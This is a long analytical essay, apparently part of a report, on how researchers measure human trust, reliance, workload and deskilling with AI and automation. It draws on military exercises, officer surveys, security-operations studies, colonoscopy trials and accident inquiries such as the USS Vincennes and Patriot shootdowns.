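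The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests awareness directly. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions such as "Which aircraft will enter missile range in the next two minutes?" Her score is the percentage of answers that match the simulation's records, so it doesn't depend on her own estimate of how much she knew. However, the freeze interrupts her work, and the questions test memory. An operator who knows where to find an aircraft's speed on the screen may not memorise it. The technique also can't be used in a live exercise with aircraft in the air, because the exercise can't be frozen.

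Schulze and colleagues avoided the interruption by waiting until after each scenario to ask participants true-or-false questions and how sure they were of their answers. A person who is 80 per cent sure on average but gets only 60 per cent right is overconfident by 0.20. Participants answered about 61 per cent correctly and were overconfident by roughly 0.1. Guessing would get half of such questions right, so someone who knew about 22 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 61 per cent. Participants had still classified 81 per cent of the vessels correctly, so either they did not need much of what the questions covered or they had forgotten it by the end of the scenario.

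Physiological measures of workload do not depend on what people report. A common one is the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under mental strain. If four successive gaps last 800, 760, 820 and 790 milliseconds, the changes between them are 40, 60 and 30, and the square root of their average square is about 45 milliseconds. Sensors can record this throughout a battle and so capture the five minutes of greatest strain. But coffee, heat, talking and fear also affect the heart, so an analyst who sees the number drop cannot be sure that workload was the reason. Pupil size, another measure, has a similar problem because it changes with screen brightness.

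Researchers using trust scales ask people to rate statements such as "I can rely on this system" from 1 to 7, and reverse the score for negative ones such as "This system is misleading". If someone rates these two 6 and 3, the 3 becomes a 5 and the average is 5.5. But no one knows what the right score is. One DASH 3 participant told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her trust was well placed if she could find the missing 20 per cent, but otherwise dangerous. To find out which it was, the organisers would have to record which plans she accepted and whether they were sound.

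Researchers sometimes combine measures of workload and performance. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes simulated combat missions in which software told crews when to switch tasks and let them share the work more flexibly. The crews alternated between missions with and without the software, which is a better design than doing all the unaided missions first. The gain in performance relative to workload varied by role and by team, so the average could improve even if the software made a crew member worse off.

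Efficiency scores of this kind can also mislead. One common formula puts performance and workload on the same scale, subtracts workload from performance and divides by the square root of 2. If the software lowers a crew's performance by 0.2 standard deviations and its workload by 0.8, the efficiency score rises by 0.42 even though the crew performs worse. Air Force scientists gathered workload data at DASH 2 and again in July 2026. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows them analysing the data on site at the July event. The Air Force's accounts of the two events include no workload figures.

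### Language models as wargame players

Some wargames concern political choices in a crisis, such as whether to fire first, and have no list of valid answers. In a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine*, 214 national-security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. Language models then faced the same decisions in the teams' place. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many individual actions. Telling a model that the players it simulated were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

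These models are now several generations old, so the specific differences may have disappeared. With any model, a choice that differs from the experts' is not necessarily wrong, because nobody knows how the crisis would have ended and the experts disagreed among themselves. The study does show that those models were poor stand-ins for a varied group of people. An officer who trained against one of them might learn its tendencies and mistake them for an opponent's.

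Interest in using AI in wargames has grown. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 a senior Air Force official said AI would transform military wargames in the coming years. Before acting on this forecast, the Air Force could run the same crisis many times with experts and with current models, then compare how widely each group's choices vary.

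### What exercises add, and who runs them

Exercises reveal things that a laboratory study or a survey of cadets would miss, such as that the winning program owed much to a company's patience with spreadsheets, or that three companies' tools can pass data to one another during a battle. The crews are also real operators who can compare the software with their own job. Claude, who sat at a battle manager's screen at the start of DASH 3, called it "an eye-opening experience" to see how much information the crews had to handle.

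The organisers have a stake in the results, though. Ohlund's team wrote the model of military decision-making that the events are meant to test, and it wants the Air Force to buy software that fits it. The companies keep the rights to what they build and hope to sell it. Henley's releases come from a public affairs office, whose job is to present the service favourably.

This is no reason to dismiss the figures, since the most damaging caveats about DASH came from Claude and Ohlund, who could have withheld them. Selective publication is a bigger worry than false numbers. The Air Force announced the best program's score but no score for crews who used it, and the 2026 events have so far produced praise from participants but no error rates.

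The missing test would fit into a single two-week DASH. Organisers could plant known errors in the software's plans and count how many the crews catch. At 20 problems an hour, with an error in one plan out of ten, a crew would face two planted errors an hour. Two crews, each working an hour a day for ten working days, would face 40 in total. That is enough to estimate a catch rate of around 50 per cent to within about 15 percentage points either way, or somewhat less precisely if the two crews differ a lot.

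## Surveys of officers and observation of security analysts at work

An exercise lasts a week or two, and participants know they are being watched. To learn how people treat software that has become part of their job, researchers can survey them or observe them at work. Military researchers have mostly used surveys. The best observational studies come from cyber defence, where analysts review machine-generated alerts around the clock.

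### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army uses in a large war, and each time rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

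This was a *conjoint experiment*, in which the researcher randomly varies several features of a product and asks participants to rate the whole. One description might be of a ground-based system that gathers intelligence with maximum precision, under shared human and machine control. It results in 20 to 22 civilian deaths, saves 200 to 220 soldiers and makes a medium contribution to the mission. No regulator oversees it, and France has adopted it too. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate the effect of precision by subtracting the average rating of all systems with moderate precision from that of all systems with maximum precision. On a scale from 0 to 1, these averages were 0.59 and 0.70, so the effect was 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale.

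| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: from 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Control: from shared to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 |
| Purpose: from strikes to gathering intelligence | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 |
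| Ground, air or space; which other countries use it | No clear effect |

The officers also trusted systems with shared control more than systems that people operate entirely by hand. They seem to have answered carefully, since their ratings agreed 87 per cent of the time when Lushenko showed them the same description before and after the other nine.

The largest effect (−0.31) is hard to interpret as trust, because each description told the officer how many civilians had died. It may mainly show that officers disapprove of killing large numbers of civilians. The officer at the farm, by contrast, has to decide whether to rely on her software before anyone knows the result. Lushenko also presents his findings as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes soldiers using a technology in a war that has already begun. He suggests that sceptics could rewrite the scenario around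 decisions such as when to end a war.

Lushenko and Sparrow had earlier surveyed future officers for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of research shows that military people trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armies should use and oversee it. Lushenko reports that British officers at a staff college weighed largely the same factors as the Americans. He notes in a piece for the Modern War Institute that studies of Australian and Korean soldiers have been more descriptive than experimental.

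Interviews with people who use targeting software every day would be more informative, but researchers do not appear to have published any. Most of what the public knows about those users comes from journalists.

### Why stated trust is a poor guide to reliance

Lushenko's survey gave the officers no advice to accept or reject, so it cannot test the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines, though he argues that his results contradict it. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) called it a serious problem that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. At West Point, the cadets' stated trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice.

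A trust rating measures an officer's general opinion of a system, but whether she relies on it in a particular case also depends on other things, such as how much time she has. Suppose one officer distrusts her software but has 20 seconds for each nomination, so she approves 97 in 100. Another trusts his software but has five minutes and a telephone, and rejects 14 in 100. The officer with the lower trust rating relies on her software more. One of Lushenko's respondents wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", and then acknowledged that AI is a big part of the future. That officer might still approve almost every nomination when short of time.

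Officers may also give the answers their service seems to want. Lushenko points out that commanders set the culture in which their subordinates adopt new technology, so some officers may profess more trust than they feel. His survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

### Alerts that are mostly false

A *security operations centre* watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Its software raises an alert when, for example, one user appears to log in from two countries within an hour. An analyst decides whether the alert matters, looks for related signals, gathers background on the machine and its user, and passes serious cases to a senior colleague.

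*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of analysts to respond less well to alerts after seeing many false ones. There are few independent measurements of how many alerts security operations centres receive, what share are false and how long analysts spend on each. Most of the available figures come from surveys by companies that sell alert-handling software and therefore have an interest in making the problem look large.

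In a hypothetical security operations centre, six analysts on an eight-hour shift receive 1,200 alerts, of which 12 are real attacks. They have 2.4 minutes per alert, but if a thorough investigation takes 15 minutes, they can investigate only 192 alerts, or 16 per cent. If they chose at random, they would find about two of the 12 attacks. The company then buys a second detector, which picks up four more attacks but doubles the number of alerts. The analysts can now investigate only 8 per cent of alerts and, choosing at random, would find on average 1.3 of the 16 attacks. Real analysts choose much better than chance, so the number of attacks they find would fall less, but they have to choose after only a glance at each alert.

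Closing most alerts quickly is sensible when nearly all are false, so a high dismissal rate does not prove that analysts are fatigued. A manager would have better evidence if analysts missed more planted attacks after a run of false alarms than after a quiet period of the same length. The periods should be equally long because attention fades during any long watch, with or without false alarms.

An officer who reviews nominations is tempted to approve them out of habit because most are right, whereas a security analyst is tempted to dismiss alerts. Both can stop looking closely at individual cases. If an officer received every raw flag from a detector of rare launchers, and ten of every eleven were false, she would be tempted to dismiss them as the analyst does.

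A headquarters could have a second program screen the flags before she sees them, as some security centres do with alerts. She would have more time for each remaining flag, but would not see the real launchers that the program had discarded.

### Three thousand questions to a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what 45 security analysts typed into GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts, who worked for the cybersecurity company eSentire and volunteered for the trial, asked 3,090 usable questions during live investigations. More than half of the analysts did the initial sorting of alerts.

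*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 31 per cent of the requests were for help understanding a command and 22 per cent were for writing or editing text. An analyst might paste in a garbled line of code from a suspect computer and ask what it does. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, reports that only 4 per cent of requests, about 120 in ten months, asked for a direct answer such as "is this malicious?".

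Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and context from the model and kept the decisions for themselves. The logs record what the analysts asked for, which is better evidence than a survey of what they think they ask for. However, the model had no access to the company's systems, and the company barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often had too little information to give a useful verdict. Analysts might ask for a verdict far more often if the model had access to the whole case.

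A question's wording also does not show how the analyst used the answer. If she asks what a command does and reads that it "downloads a hidden program, a common method of attack", she has in effect been given a verdict on whether it is malicious. The researchers classified the questions and did not measure whether the investigations became more accurate.

The analysts also used the model rarely. Forty-five people asked 3,090 questions over 42 weeks, or about 1.6 questions per person per week, and a few enthusiasts asked a large share of them. By contrast, an officer whose screen shows a machine's label on every truck gets those labels without asking and cannot easily avoid reading them.

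For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security staff who had used language models. The staff valued the models for reports and summaries, but most rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. They blamed the models' limits less than their own centres' lack of readiness and people's tendency to rely on the models too much. The eSentire analysts, however, most often consulted GPT-4 about technical evidence during an investigation. They may not have regarded asking about one command as handing over the analysis, or people may describe their habits more cautiously than they behave. The two studies covered different people, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

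Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by doing the job themselves. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers built an AI assistant for a working security centre, served there as analysts and observed how their colleagues used it. They could see when colleagues ignored its answers, which would not appear in a log of questions. However, they were not independent evaluators, because they had built the assistant themselves.

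The same paper describes an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work could take less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. Omissions are harder to catch than factual errors, because an officer can check a doubtful sentence in an intelligence summary against its source, but has to read all the sources to find out what is missing.

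*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that practitioners treat AI as an aid rather than an autonomous decision-maker. This is reassuring about how they intend to use AI, but it does not show how often they catch its mistakes.

### The argument that command judgement fades

People who use software for years may also get worse at working without it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) apply this worry to military commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders acquire this ability through education, experience and repeated independent decisions. If software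 proposes the answers, commanders mostly practise approving them, so experienced officers exercise their judgement less and young ones may never develop it.

They add that headquarters with similar software will overlook the same things, and that commanders who use the software cannot see the political choices its designers made. They want officers to record their reasoning, routinely challenge the software's output and keep a way of working without it.

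The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and borrowed findings. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people accept 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when they are demonstrably wrong. The results were similar for the Wharton puzzles, but the West Point cadets followed wrong advice only about 8 per cent of the time, so no single range describes people in general.

Practice may not always create good command judgement. Kahneman and Klein hold that it builds reliable intuition only where there are dependable cues and prompt feedback. A general who has fought in one war may never have had either for his largest decisions, in which case he has no such skill for software to erode. The argument that software erodes skill is stronger for narrower skills, such as recognising vehicles, which officers can practise on pictures with known answers.

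### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known direct measurement of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. All had done more than 2,000 examinations, and they averaged 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, much as the officer's software draws a box around a truck. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on.

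| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points within about three months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

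The number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain the decline, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues list this weakness too. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

The last column of the table adds to the doubt, because even with the AI on, the doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become worse and the software only partly made up for it. But the figures would look the same if the busier clinics or different patients had cut detection by six points every day and the AI had added back three when it was on.

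It is also unclear whether the doctors' skill faded from disuse, because they still did 648 examinations without the AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as before. If the AI caused the fall, it more likely changed how they looked at the screen, perhaps because they had begun to wait for the software's marks. They found advanced adenomas at about the same rate in both periods, roughly six per 100 examinations, though such small numbers could hide a real change.

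In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor whose software watches for growths may give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel, which is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills they need when the software fails. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate scores with and without it. In reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and cited research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

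### No loss in Norway, and no military test

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial looked for the same loss and found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

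| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. This design tests removal more directly than the Polish one, but the study had too few doctors to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, a fall to about 23 per cent would still be within the margin of error. The AI had also not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

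Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether doctors perform worse without AI after months of using it. No armed force seems to have published a comparable test, though one would be simple to run for vehicle recognition. Officers would label old pictures without help before they received the software, then label similar ones a year later, again without help. Detecting a fall from 80 to 74 per cent correct would take roughly 770 answers each time, or about 20 pictures labelled by each of 40 officers. A second group that did not receive the software would show whether scores had fallen for some other reason.

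Such a test would not cover lieutenants who have used the software since their first day, because they have no score from before they used it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors are the nearest comparison. They found more polyps while the AI was on but, after adjustment for differences between patients, did no better without it than they had at the start. If lieutenants learn in the same way, their scores with the software will overstate what they can do when an enemy jams it.

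## Investigations of past military accidents and near-accidents

After a military decision kills the wrong people, investigators sometimes use recordings and testimony to reconstruct it almost second by second, in much more detail than surveys or logs of routine work provide. Their reports can explain how one crew came to follow or ignore a machine, but not how often crews do either.

### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

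On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military shared with airlines. The Airbus was bound for Dubai and had left 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar, computers and weapons.

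| Local time | What Aegis recorded (nautical miles, feet) | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New contact 47 miles away | A crew member labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor checks an airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing | The supervisor reports a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
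| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship reports an F-14 to headquarters; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet, climbing | The captain hears that the plane is descending and decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The first missile leaves the ship |

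The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible air threat. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Aegis tracked the plane accurately but could not tell what type of aircraft it was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the Navy's report that identifying the type was "still a matter for human judgment". The report does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this identification. They cite the crew's decision as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

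The airliner's transponder, a radio that answers identification signals, sent only a Mode III code, which Aegis recorded. Civilian aircraft send Mode III codes, but military aircraft can too, and Iranian military aircraft had been doing so, sometimes while following airline routes.

The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 largely because of a different machine reading, the Mode II code 1100. Mode II codes are military, and the crew knew that Iranian F-14s had used 1100. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airfield because he had to move it by hand. He saw 1100 once and reported an F-14. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield, and the weather that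 day carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis's main computers never attached the code to the airliner.

The crew trusted a misleading reading from one machine and overlooked correct altitudes from another. From about 15 miles out, the sailor who relayed tracking information kept reporting that the plane was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the sailor might have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief, much as the data-frame account of sensemaking would predict.

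Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed on these reports without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This was not algorithm aversion, because Aegis had produced no recommendation for him to reject.

The displays made that mistake easier to make. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude, so he depended on somebody else to read it out. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to those screens and finding a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft. *Blaming Men Not Machines*, *Time* magazine's account of the leaked findings, reported that the blame had fallen on the operators, but these recommendations suggest that the design contributed too.

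The reviewers disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the plane. Fogarty thought that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the ship's own data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe was doubtful, arguing that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was flying straight at his ship and had not responded to any warning.

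The crew of another American ship, the USS Sides, did better with similar data. Two of them judged the contact to be a pilgrim flight, and their captain, who saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat. This gives Fogarty's view some support, but the Sides was not in the gunfight and the plane was not heading for it.

Extra time helps an officer only if the information he receives during it is accurate. Rogers first intended to fire at 20 miles but waited until the plane was about 10 miles away, which gave him roughly another minute and a half. In that time he received the false reports that the plane was descending, so the delay made it seem more dangerous.

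### Two friendly aircraft and the Patriot

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used its Patriot air-defence system to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Before dawn on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

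On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 on a bombing run near Karbala and killed its pilot, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported. This time the aircraft was misclassified as a ballistic missile.

The British board of inquiry listed several causes of the Tornado's loss:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, and the Tornado's descent met them.
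- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

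If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they could have died if the symbol had been right.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, describes the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". It considers this necessary under heavy missile attack but poorly suited to Iraq, where crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days among some 41,000 coalition flights. However, the crew launched the missile that shot down the Tornado. The British board's phrase "autonomous operation" refers to the battery working with only weak links to its headquarters, not to the software firing by itself.

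*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army review of how well the system had been fitted to its users, traces the problem back many years. It reports that earlier tests had revealed classification errors, but developers did not fully fix them and the crews' training did not include warnings about them. That training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

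According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had faded. This is a rare official claim of military deskilling, though the briefing attributes the loss to the choice of training, not the use of software.

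Hawley attributes the shootdowns to automation bias, and the crews' training makes this plausible. But a crew with a minute to decide, no reply from the aircraft and a poor link to headquarters had little evidence that the software was wrong. A crew whose trust in the software matched its reliability might have fired too. Most of the useful remedies, such as tighter criteria, working radios and the missing codes, were beyond the crews' control.

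The record looks worse when measured against engagements than against flights. Of the 11 engagements in which American crews fired, two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. This amounts to one shootdown for about every 20,500 coalition flights. The two figures differ so much because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, just as ordinary vehicles far outnumber launchers. The record does not show how often the software misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire.

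### What is known about Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by several more. He correctly judged the warning to be false. These facts are well established, but no official Soviet inquiry appears to be public, so most other details come from interviews and memoirs published from the 1990s onwards.

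Accounts differ on how Petrov responded to the alarm. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) writes that he decided not to alert his superiors. But Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. By that account, he told his commanders about the alarm and gave them his opinion of it.

Petrov said he was far from certain, but doubted the warning because a real attack would have involved far more missiles, the satellite system was new and ground radar had confirmed nothing. These were good reasons, but he was recalling them years later, after he knew he had been right. The Vincennes inquiry shows how unreliable such memories can be even after a few days. Several of the crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet shortly before or during the attack. According to the tapes, it fell to that height 33 seconds after the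 missile hit it.

Petrov's doubt about the alarm was reasonable, whatever his exact thoughts were. Suppose that the chance of a surprise attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and that the new system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then be about 100 times as likely to be false as real. Even if the tensions of 1983 made an attack ten times more likely, an alarm would still be false about ten times out of eleven.

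Petrov could not launch anything, and nobody knows what his commanders would have done with a warning that their radars did not confirm. Crediting him with saving the world, as Keating notes people sometimes do, therefore goes beyond the evidence.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces looking for a second attacker followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. They had intelligence that the attacker might use such a car, one of the most common in Kabul. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching him saw men load containers into the car and thought the containers held explosives, but they probably held water. When he reached home, a drone strike killed him and nine relatives, seven of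 them children.

The military at first said it had successfully struck a bomber. It admitted its mistake on 17 September, after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the laws of war. The drone's video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought viewers could easily have missed the child. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. In his public findings, he did not blame AI.

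Eight hours of surveillance can worsen confirmation bias by giving watchers more ambiguous events to interpret. Suppose the watchers saw ten events, such as a stop at an office or a bag changing hands, each 1.1 times as likely for a bomber as for an aid worker. Together, these should have raised the odds that the person was a bomber by a factor of 2.6. If the watchers treated each event as twice as likely for a bomber, they would have raised the odds more than a thousandfold, although no single judgement would have looked outrageous.

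Software that reported every stop and every bag could have produced the same error faster. A program that compared the car's movements with those of other white Corollas might have made that error less likely, but only if somebody had thought to request the comparison.

### Trusting and distrusting the same machines

| | People relied on it | People rejected or overlooked it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's information was right | Patriot crews fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles | Vincennes: the altitude of a climbing airliner |
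| The machine's information was wrong or misleading | Patriot crews fired at two friendly aircraft; Vincennes: the stray F-14 code | Petrov: the false launch warning |

Kabul has no place in this table, because the mistaken identification came from people watching a video.

A general instruction to trust machines more would have helped with the airliner's altitude but not with the stray code, and it would not have made the Patriot crews safer. An instruction to trust machines less also has drawbacks. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot crews had destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. They did so with the same equipment and training that led them to kill three allied airmen.

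If Petrov's account is right, he had an advantage over the Patriot crews because ground radar could confirm or contradict the satellites. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable check. The Vincennes crew had the aircraft's altitude on their consoles, but the people involved in the decision to fire did not use it.

A military's response to one accident can make the opposite accident more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then made clear to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty's report on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, lists the attack on the Stark among the reasons for Captain Rogers's decision to fire.

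### What accident reports leave out

Investigators rarely study decisions that go well, so accident reports cannot measure the risk of trusting or distrusting a machine. Suppose that crews follow their software in 9,500 decisions, six of which end in accidents, and overrule it in 500, four of which end in accidents. The accident rate is nearly 13 times as high when crews overrule the software, but someone who read only the ten accident reports might conclude that trust was the greater danger, because six of them involve trust. Even the rates would not show which choice was safer, because crews might overrule the software mainly in difficult cases.

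The Vincennes report contains a few figures on uneventful decisions. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Only two of those aircraft were airliners, so a captain might infer that an aircraft suspicious enough to challenge was almost certainly military. Crews must have left most airliners alone, since at least 1,775 airline flights passed through one control centre in the region in a single week that July. Nobody recorded how crews recognised them. Challenges could also be dangerous. In June, a British Airways flight narrowly missed another airliner after turning as the USS Halyburton directed.

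Hindsight makes some of the evidence look clearer than it was. A reader who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner notices that an officer said it might be one, but Rogers heard this as one remark among many during a gunfight. An armed force could test for this effect by mixing the same records with records of contacts that turned out to be hostile, then giving them all to reviewers who do not know the outcomes.

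The institutions involved also investigated themselves. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the Gulf. Crowe, who reviewed his report, had given the public the first account of the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside it. Crist wanted to censure the air-warfare adviser, but Crowe opposed this and the defence secretary withdrew the censure. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' recollections, a former State Department official describes the government as being in "full damage-control mode".

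Two institutions can also emphasise different causes of the same accident. In its public statement on the Tornado, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's transponder and said that the Patriot crew had followed procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed on both points but also criticised the Patriot's criteria, the crew's training and the rules.

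Secrecy makes such differences hard to resolve. The full Defense Science Board report is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release findings on the F/A-18, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that in another friendly-fire case from 2003, in which an American aircraft killed a British soldier, the US report became public only in September 2005 and with heavy redactions.

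But internal investigators are not always lenient. Fogarty contradicted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and some of the harshest criticism of the Patriot came from the Army's own board. They could do this because they had tapes and classified files that an outside critic would have lacked.

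## Reports from wars in which AI helps to choose targets

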